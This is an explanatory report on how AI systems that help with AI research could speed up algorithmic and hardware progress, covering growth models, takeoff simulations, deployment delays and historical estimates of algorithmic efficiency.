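# AI systems that do AI research: how far they speed up algorithms and cheapen computing, and what delays to their use would change

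## How AI research can speed up AI research, and where a delay enters

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own AI systems to build better ones. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists writing code, analysing research papers and generating training data among the tasks that AI systems were already helping with. AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. Unlike most other automation, it can improve the systems that do the work. A model that helps researchers train a better model has helped make its own successor, which can then take on more of the research. A welding robot, by contrast, makes cars that don't help build better robots.

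Outside evaluators have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, a question that for years mostly theorists and forecasters had studied. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of help from AI.

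The first question is how strong the loop is, meaning how much faster algorithms improve and how much cheaper computing becomes when AI does more of the research. The second is how a delay affects the loop. A regulator could hold a new model back, its developer could release it late, or the people who could use it could be slow to change how they work.

### More computation, better software

According to Forethought, AI progress comes from using more computation or writing better software. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, and the extra computation was enough to turn a model that mostly produced incoherent text into one that could hold a conversation and write working code. Developers get more computation when they spend more money or when hardware researchers design chips that do more work per dollar.

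In this literature, "software" covers nearly everything except the hardware, including the model's structure, the training procedure, the choice and cleaning of data, and the tools that let a finished model browse the web or run a program. Algorithmic progress is improvement in these methods, which lets a developer get the same capability with less computation, or more capability with the same computation. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because data matters so much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year and trained small models on the combinations. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain. The split may differ at the leading companies, which train far larger models and keep their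 data and methods secret.

Researchers often put computation and software on one scale, called effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, writes it for the largest training run as

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$} \times \$$$

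where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, the middle term is how many of them a dollar buys, and the last term is the money spent.

A hypothetical developer spends $10 million on a training run when a dollar buys $10^{17}$ FLOP, so it gets $10^{24}$ FLOP. Five years later it spends $100 million, chips do three times as much work per dollar, and better methods make one FLOP worth ten of the old ones (the tenfold figure is the Open Philanthropy report's illustration for 2020 to 2025). Physical computation has grown 30-fold. Effective compute, the amount of computation a rival using the old methods would need to train an equally good model, has grown 300-fold to $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add. Spending contributes about 3.3 doublings, chips 1.6 and software 3.3, for a total of 8.2.

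Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it assumes that the earlier methods would have produced the later model if given enough computation. This is reasonable for a training procedure that reaches the same result with half the chips. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting GPT-3.5 for conversation and giving it a simple interface. Forethought uses this example to show how hard software progress is to measure, and suspects that new capabilities of this kind have mattered more than efficiency.

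### The software loop and the hardware loop

In the software loop, a researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, runs an experiment on a small model and uses the result to decide whether to try the idea at a larger scale. Ideas that keep working go into the next big training run. An AI model can help at any of these steps, and if it helps enough, the next model arrives sooner or is better. That model then helps search for further improvements.

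A developer has to divide its chips among experiments, final training runs and serving customers. The computing power that goes to experiments is called research compute, and its limited supply is the main reason to doubt that more or faster AI researchers would mean proportionally faster progress. Ten times as many ideas are of limited use to a company that can test only as many as before. Forethought takes this obstacle seriously, along with the months it can take to train each new generation of models. It answers that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can test more ideas as the software improves. But further improvements get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on whether a doubling of research effort brings more or less than one doubling of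 software efficiency.

In the hardware loop, a model lowers the price of computation by helping engineers design chips, tune the low-level programs that run on them, or manage a data centre's workload. Developers then use more computation to train a better model, which can help with the next round of engineering.

Some of these gains come quickly, since a faster low-level program can run on existing chips. A new chip design takes longer to put to use, because a factory has to make the chips and package them with memory, and a data centre needs a building and a supply of electricity. Those steps take as long as before even if AI cuts a design job from a month to a day. Many sceptics of very fast AI progress base their argument on such delays, and expect physical work in hardware research and production to set the pace. The software loop has no such step, so Forethought examines it separately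 and asks how far it could go with the world's stock of chips held constant.

Money connects the two loops, because customers pay for good models and developers spend part of that revenue on more computing power. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 it covers. A model can speed up its developer's research while it is still secret, but it cannot earn subscription fees until customers can use it.

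### Two measures of progress

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen before. A base model is what comes out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over all the pieces of text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If $p$ were always one half, the loss would be about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

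Developers also report the same quantity as log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats perplexity and loss as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argues that training a better predictor, or equivalently a better compressor of text, underlies most advances in AI. The article also made public OpenAI's own figures for 13 base models. OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate readings of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. Small differences on this scale can matter a great deal.

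Loss can miss large gains in capability. After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that in OpenAI's figures loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it varies with the test text and with how a model splits text into pieces.

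The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. This allows models from many years apart to be compared on one scale, even after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored about 158.6.

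The method comes from educational testing, where pupils may sit different exams. Every model gets a capability $C$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and a statistical fit finds the values that best match the formula

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how much each extra point of capability raises the expected score. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, Epoch AI expects a model at 140 to score 25% and a model at 150 to score 72%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a gentler slope, the same ten points raise the expected score only from 39% to 59%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations in capability, including any caused by automating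 AI research. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, relies mostly on internal benchmarks. According to public notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

ECI can rise even when loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download and found that, with the base model's loss held fixed, their ECI rose about half as fast as the best scores among such models. If the leading companies' secret models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, tracking loss alone would miss much of their progress.

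### Three kinds of delay

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to its own researchers in February and releases it to the public in May.

The internal-use delay is the time during which a developer does not use, or is not allowed to use, a finished model in its own research. Here it is one month, and it directly affects the software loop. Researchers keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the new model's advantage over the old one during that month.

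The release delay is the time the developer withholds the finished model from the public or from customers. It lasts four months, from January to May. It postpones revenue, and therefore some of the money for more chips. It also keeps the model from people outside the company who might use it to improve AI, such as university researchers and engineers at independent chip makers, so it can slow the hardware loop even when the developer's own research continues at full speed. But the delay may also free chips for the developer's experiments for a while, because a model without customers needs no chips to serve them, unless customers of the older model are still using those chips.

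Adoption lag starts when an organisation gets access to a model and ends when it has reorganised its work to benefit. Say the company's researchers use the new model in February as they used the old one, for help with code. If they don't have the checks in place to trust it with whole experiments until April, their adoption lag is two months. A chip maker that gets the model in May may need far longer. The Open Philanthropy report counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform if adapting their work to the AI would be profitable for organisations, and if they could do so within a year by making it a priority. That year is part of the definition rather than a measured lag, and an organisation with other priorities could take longer. Adoption lag affects whichever loop includes the people who must change how they work.

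A rule can delay a model's release without delaying the company's internal use of it, or the reverse, so confusing the two delays, as people often do, matters for policy. If a regulator blocks the model's release until August, the release delay grows from four months to seven, but the company's researchers still have the model from February. If a rule instead lets the company use the model internally only after outside tests that end in May, the internal-use delay grows from one month to four and the release date stays the same. Developers do have models that the public does not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's work at Anthropic covered performance data for both released and unreleased models.

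Formal models of the loop have tended to leave delays out. The Open Philanthropy model ignores the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, and its author adjusted the results by eye to allow for this. The model gives a rough estimate of how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The best guess was about 12 years if AI automation had no effect on research or the economy, and about 5 years with those effects included. A permanent delay to all use of AI would correspond to the 12-year path, while delaying one model by a few months should leave the world much closer to the 5-year path.

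## What growth models say about a loop that feeds itself

Most formal models of the loop build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. The number of researchers had grown exponentially for decades, yet income per person kept growing at about the same rate. Jones explained this by arguing that new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research but lasts only while the research effort keeps growing. If AI does the research, that effort can grow as fast as the software does.

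### The growth equation

For AI software, the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}\,L^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it improves. $L$ is research labour, and the constant $k$ only converts units.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda), between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's efforts when they work in parallel, and for steps that have to wait for others. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast.

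The exponent $\beta$ (beta) sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which leaves the growth rate of software on the left:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by about 30%, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. To keep the growth rate steady, $L^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$. That happens when $\lambda$ times the growth rate of labour, $g_L$, equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of software, $g_A$. The ratio of the two growth rates is the returns to research:

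$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_L} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

$r$ is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $r$ is 1.2, so doubling the effort improves software 2.3-fold. "Effort" strictly means all the research done so far, but when labour grows at a steady exponential rate, the running total grows at that rate too. Researchers can therefore estimate $r$ from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew.

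### When the researchers are software

Suppose that AI can do all the research and that the stock of chips is fixed. Forethought illustrates this case with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one of them. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

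The equation gives the general rule. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Writing $L = cA$, where $c$ is a constant, gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

When $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which means $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, because the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. When $r$ is below 1, they don't fully make up for it, and the growth rate falls. In both cases, each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

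With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so that $r = 1.2$, that factor is about 0.93. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes 28 days and the eleventh takes half a month. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about seven and a half months. With $\beta = 0.75$, $r$ falls to 0.8 and the factor is about 1.11, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Even a loop that slows in this way can bring a great deal of progress if it starts fast. If the first doubling again takes a month, ten doublings take almost 17 months, and the eleventh takes nearly three months.

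People who use the equation expect $r$ to fall towards zero as software approaches its physical limits, though they disagree about how far away those limits are. If $r$ stayed at 1.2 instead, the equation would give infinitely good software after about 15 months.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy put this kind of equation inside a model of the whole economy, the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson used "takeoff" to mean the transition from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The model calculates output from inputs using three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each function combines capital, human labour and effective compute at a given level of automation, and the results determine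 how much capital, compute and automation are available in the next time step. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of capital.

The model ties automation to the size of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that AI could perform every cognitive task after a run of $10^{36}$ FLOP using 2020 methods, and 20% of tasks after a run one ten-thousandth that size. The evidence for this ten-thousandfold gap was limited. It included the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the relation between brain size and intelligence in humans and other animals. Davidson thought any gap from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold was plausible.

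AI starts to speed up research well before it can do all of it. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the rest, and research output doubles, provided AI at least keeps up on its own half. With far more AI labour, output rises further, but the tasks that still need people limit how far. For a share $x$ of tasks automated, Davidson's best guess put the boost between $1/(1-x)$ and $1/(1-x)^3$. That is roughly 1.2-fold to 2-fold at 20% automation, 2-fold to 8-fold at 50%, and 4-fold to 60-fold at 75%. The formula has no threshold below which AI labour makes no difference. These are immediate boosts, and they shrink later as the faster research uses up the easier improvements.

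Davidson also assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and then pour money into chips, research and training runs. In the model, each doubling of cumulative research spending would produce about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, but only 1.25 doublings in software efficiency. Hardware research was therefore a large part of this loop, whereas most later models concentrate on software.

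Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. In the median run, AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2043, after a takeoff of about three years. The takeoff lasted less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth. (The separate description of the model gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years.) When Davidson assumed that full automation needed far less computation, typically $10^{31}$ FLOP, the median date moved to about 2034 and the takeoff shrank to 1.7 years.

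Most of the acceleration came shortly before full automation. The median doubling time for software was 2.4 years five years before full automation and about ten weeks one year before. In the model, for a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap between partly capable and fully capable AI slows the takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because the weaker systems start helping with research earlier.

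Some of the rates of progress assumed in 2023 now look slow. Most measurements at the time found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson deliberately assumed 2.5 years for the methods that would lead to full automation. Two years later, Davidson was using a doubling time of six months.

### Acceleration without new hardware

In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, argued that the software loop could plausibly accelerate on fixed hardware. Their argument starts with the number of automated researchers. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips used to train a model can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that a leading developer's training chips could already run hundreds of thousands, and expected many millions within a few years. The first systems might be slow. If a system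 needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But better software would soon shorten that time. As a rough guess, the efficiency of AI software would go from doubling every six months to every month or two.

Whether progress kept accelerating after that would depend on $r$. Eth and Davidson estimated $r$ at between about 1 and 4, based on past progress in several areas of computing. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power to experiment with every year and automated researchers on fixed hardware would not. The lower range extends to both sides of 1, so the historical evidence doesn't show whether progress would accelerate or fade. They thought acceleration reasonably likely but said they couldn't be confident either way.

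Suppose software's first doubling takes a month, ignoring the losses from working in parallel. With $r$ at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson thought this roughly comparable to the progress that software, chips and spending together produced in a year at the time. With $r$ at 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

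Eth and Davidson also used an example to show how efficiency gains could shorten long training runs. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. They concluded that retraining would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a developer starts using AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour immediately grows 900-fold, while the computing power for research stays the same. The simulation includes no pause to check that the new systems are safe or legal.

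To allow for the fixed computing power, Davidson and Houlden replace $L$ in the growth equation with a mixture of labour and compute,

$$R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is research compute and $\alpha$ (alpha) is the weight on labour. They set $\alpha$ at one half. This halves the benefit of extra researchers, so $r$ becomes $\lambda\alpha/\beta$. Their median values give $r = 1.2$, as in the first example above, but each doubling now takes 0.97 of the time of the one before instead of 0.93. A given $r$ says whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly.

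The model also assumes a limit to how far software can improve. Each doubling lowers $r$ by a fixed amount, until $r$ reaches zero at the limit and progress stops. In the median case, $r$ starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Software progress therefore accelerates for a while and then slows down, with most of the possible improvement still ahead.

The simulation draws four inputs at random from the ranges below.

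| Input | Range and median | Evidence | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times; 8 | Surveys and interviews with AI researchers | What research would be like with 900 times the labour |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 to 3.6; 1.2 | Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition | Five adjustments to that estimate |
| Room for improvement before the ceiling | $10^6$ to $10^{16}$ times; $10^{11}$ | A rough estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning | How much better than human learning is possible |
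| Benefit of parallel labour, $\lambda\alpha$ | 0.15 to 0.6; 0.3 | Little direct evidence | The weights on labour and compute |

The returns to research are the best measured of the four, but even that estimate depends heavily on adjustments. Davidson and Houlden double Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 because more efficient training can also produce more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They lower it to 3 because research compute is fixed, then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to invent new methods for, and finally to 1.2 because the easiest improvements will be gone by 2030. The final number is close to the measured one only because the upward and downward guesses nearly cancel.

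There is no historical measurement of the immediate speed-up. When asked directly, five researchers estimated a 2-fold to 20-fold speed-up for AI progress overall, which Davidson and Houlden convert to about 10-fold for software. The same researchers' estimates of the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and better small experiments, gave a figure of 28-fold. A calculation with the growth model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy gains.

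To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully capable system takes $10^{28}$ FLOP to train, about 10,000 times their estimate for a human lifetime of learning. They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. A human expert sees little data relative to the brain's size, spends much of the day on things unrelated to work, and can't copy knowledge directly from a colleague. They assign a number to each handicap and multiply the numbers together. They call the result a massive remaining uncertainty.

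The simulation gives about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, from software and computing power together. Davidson and Houlden assume software has contributed half of that progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

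Most of that result comes from the immediate speed-up, which is the least measured part of the model. To make six years of software progress in one year, software has to improve six times as fast as before on average. The chance of drawing a speed-up of at least six from Davidson and Houlden's range is 60%. The chance of drawing at least 20, which ten years of overall progress would need, is 17%. Both are almost the same as the simulation's final probabilities, which suggests that the later acceleration in some runs and slowdown in others roughly balance out. The feedback still matters greatly within a single run.

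Other changes made less difference. When Davidson and Houlden accounted for retraining by using some of the software gains to shorten training runs, the probabilities barely changed. When they let AI's contribution build up over five years instead of arriving at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because that version also assumed a higher starting $r$ and more room for improvement.

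### A loop that runs through money

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI and the economy as a three-part loop. Investment pays for effective compute, which lets AI take over tasks from workers. This automation raises economic output, and people invest some of that output in more AI.

The equations for research look familiar. For software efficiency $S$,

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

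where $I$ is spending on software research, $\phi$ (phi) plays the part of $\beta$, and $\theta$ (theta) is a constant. Hardware has its own version. The important change is that money has replaced research labour. In Davidson's models, a better AI system directly becomes a better researcher. In *GATE*, it makes the economy richer, and the extra wealth pays for research. The model can therefore explore how investment responds to AI, but it doesn't represent a company whose secret model speeds up its own research before earning any revenue.

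*GATE* also puts more constraints on hardware. Better hardware only helps with chips bought afterwards, and the faster the world tries to expand its computing capacity, the more each additional unit costs. Chips wear out quickly, and both software and hardware approach limits.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner decides how much the economy consumes and invests to get the most consumption over time. In the basic version this planner, unlike real investors, knows the future, so investment in AI can rise long before the benefits arrive. Epoch AI added an optional version in which investors are unsure how much computation automation needs and learn as they go, and another in which they invest too little because others share the benefits of their research. Even with these additions, the model leaves out the supply of data and treats the tasks in the economy as a fixed list for AI to automate.

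### Models from 2026

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the standard equation with values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9, taken from earlier research. The group has more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This case is more dramatic than Davidson and Houlden's because it keeps $r$ constant, while theirs lowers it with every doubling. Chan and colleagues also list possible obstacles, including a shortage of data, long training runs and tasks that prove hard to automate.

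The last of these has received most of the theoretical attention in 2026. In July, Davidson, Houlden and two economists, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, modelled hardware and software research together. According to Chan and colleagues, the four found that progress could in principle explode even if some tasks were hard to automate, provided that AI took over the others fast enough. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples, with AI able to reach every apple up to a certain height. AI labour is plentiful in their model, so progress depends on how high AI can reach.

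In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish what AI can do from how cheaply it does it, and focus on quantities that companies could measure. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues judge that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed challenge to the standard equation. If a model measures all research labour on one scale, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, in such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a brilliant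 one.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Each has its own returns to research:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

Efficiency's returns, $r_E$, depend on $\eta$ (eta), which measures how strongly better technology raises efficiency. Capability's returns, $r_C$, depend on $\mu$ (mu), which measures how quickly better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. They also depend on $\sigma$ (sigma), which is higher when extra work on one task more easily makes up for too little on another.

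Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. People always have some tasks left in this model, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

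Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been improving about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures is 1.07, just above the threshold.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to computing power. Converting the time horizon into a share of research automated requires knowing how much research time goes into tasks of different lengths, which no company has published. Tadepalli uses the 96 tasks in METR's test instead, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting $r_C$ is 3.45, well above 1. But METR assembled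 its tasks to test AI models, and they may be a poor guide to how researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI spend their time.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs come from noisy data about the past. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments and training, and includes only what is needed to run automated researchers.

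In these results, whether an explosion happens depends most on the speed of efficiency progress. Knowing that speed exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion happened in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Published estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten.

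## What the historical record shows about algorithmic progress

Researchers infer the efficiency of AI software by choosing a level of performance, finding models from different years that reached it, and comparing how much computation each took to train. If a model from 2012 took 1,000 units of computation and a model from 2016 got the same score with 125, efficiency doubled three times in four years, or once every 16 months.

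OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Forethought, which collected these figures, also lists faster but rougher estimates from OpenAI, such as a doubling every 4 months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Algorithms in general don't improve this reliably. In an analysis covering several decades, nearly half of all families of algorithms hardly improved on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

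### Newer estimates

This method is hard to extend to recent models, because tests soon become too easy and companies often keep their training computation secret. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues got around the first problem by using the capability scale behind the ECI. They related a model's capability $C$ to its training computation $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability extra computation brings, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same methods. It averaged 0.168. Among the best models of their time, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on which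 generation is used to estimate $k$. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. With statistical error included, the factor could be anywhere from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. This figure usefully includes improvements made after pretraining, but it relies on only two model families to estimate the effect of compute, one of which is Llama 3.1.

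*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates of how long it takes for the computation needed for a given level of performance to halve. Epoch AI estimated 8 months for the period from 2012 to 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed 6 months, and the falling prices of openly available models imply 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were three separate measurements of the same thing.

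Ho later reviewed the published estimates of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The error bars ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. There are so few models to compare that a single pair can produce absurd results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If progress continued for a year at that rate, it would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement.

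Statistical models smooth out such accidents but require assumptions. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year, including improvements after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

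### Where the gains came from

If software efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found such a gain hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are, and suggested that better data and algorithms whose benefits grow with the size of the training run might explain it.

In Patel and Han's experiment, better data brought a larger gain than better model design. This supports the first explanation, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Some data comes from other models, as in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. Efficiency estimates usually count only the small model's training, so they can show a huge gain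 that depended on first training the large model.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach is more cautious about the role of data quality. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the largest version of GPT-2, he matched its score on a test of everyday reasoning with less than a third of the text that OpenAI had probably used. But OpenAI had probably trained its model on the same documents about ten times, and Karpathy also chose a better amount of text for the model's size. Gundlach suspects that better text alone accounted for only a two- to fourfold gain.

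To test the second explanation, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying their separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but together they produced only a 7.9-fold improvement, so their benefits partly overlapped. Epoch AI estimated a 22,000-fold improvement for the same years.

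Larger models explained much of the gap. Until 2017, language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time while updating a running memory. The transformer, introduced that year, can relate all the pieces of a passage to one another directly. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that, at that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computation needed 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text, multiplied that saving by 3.7, and all the other changes together multiplied it by 2.6. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of the doublings in it.

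Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year even though the developer invents nothing new, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

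These results come from very small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of computation. Researchers have also spent years learning to train transformers well, and similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. Gundlach and colleagues think better data could partly explain why the estimate is still 6.5 times smaller than Epoch AI's.

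### Estimating the returns to research

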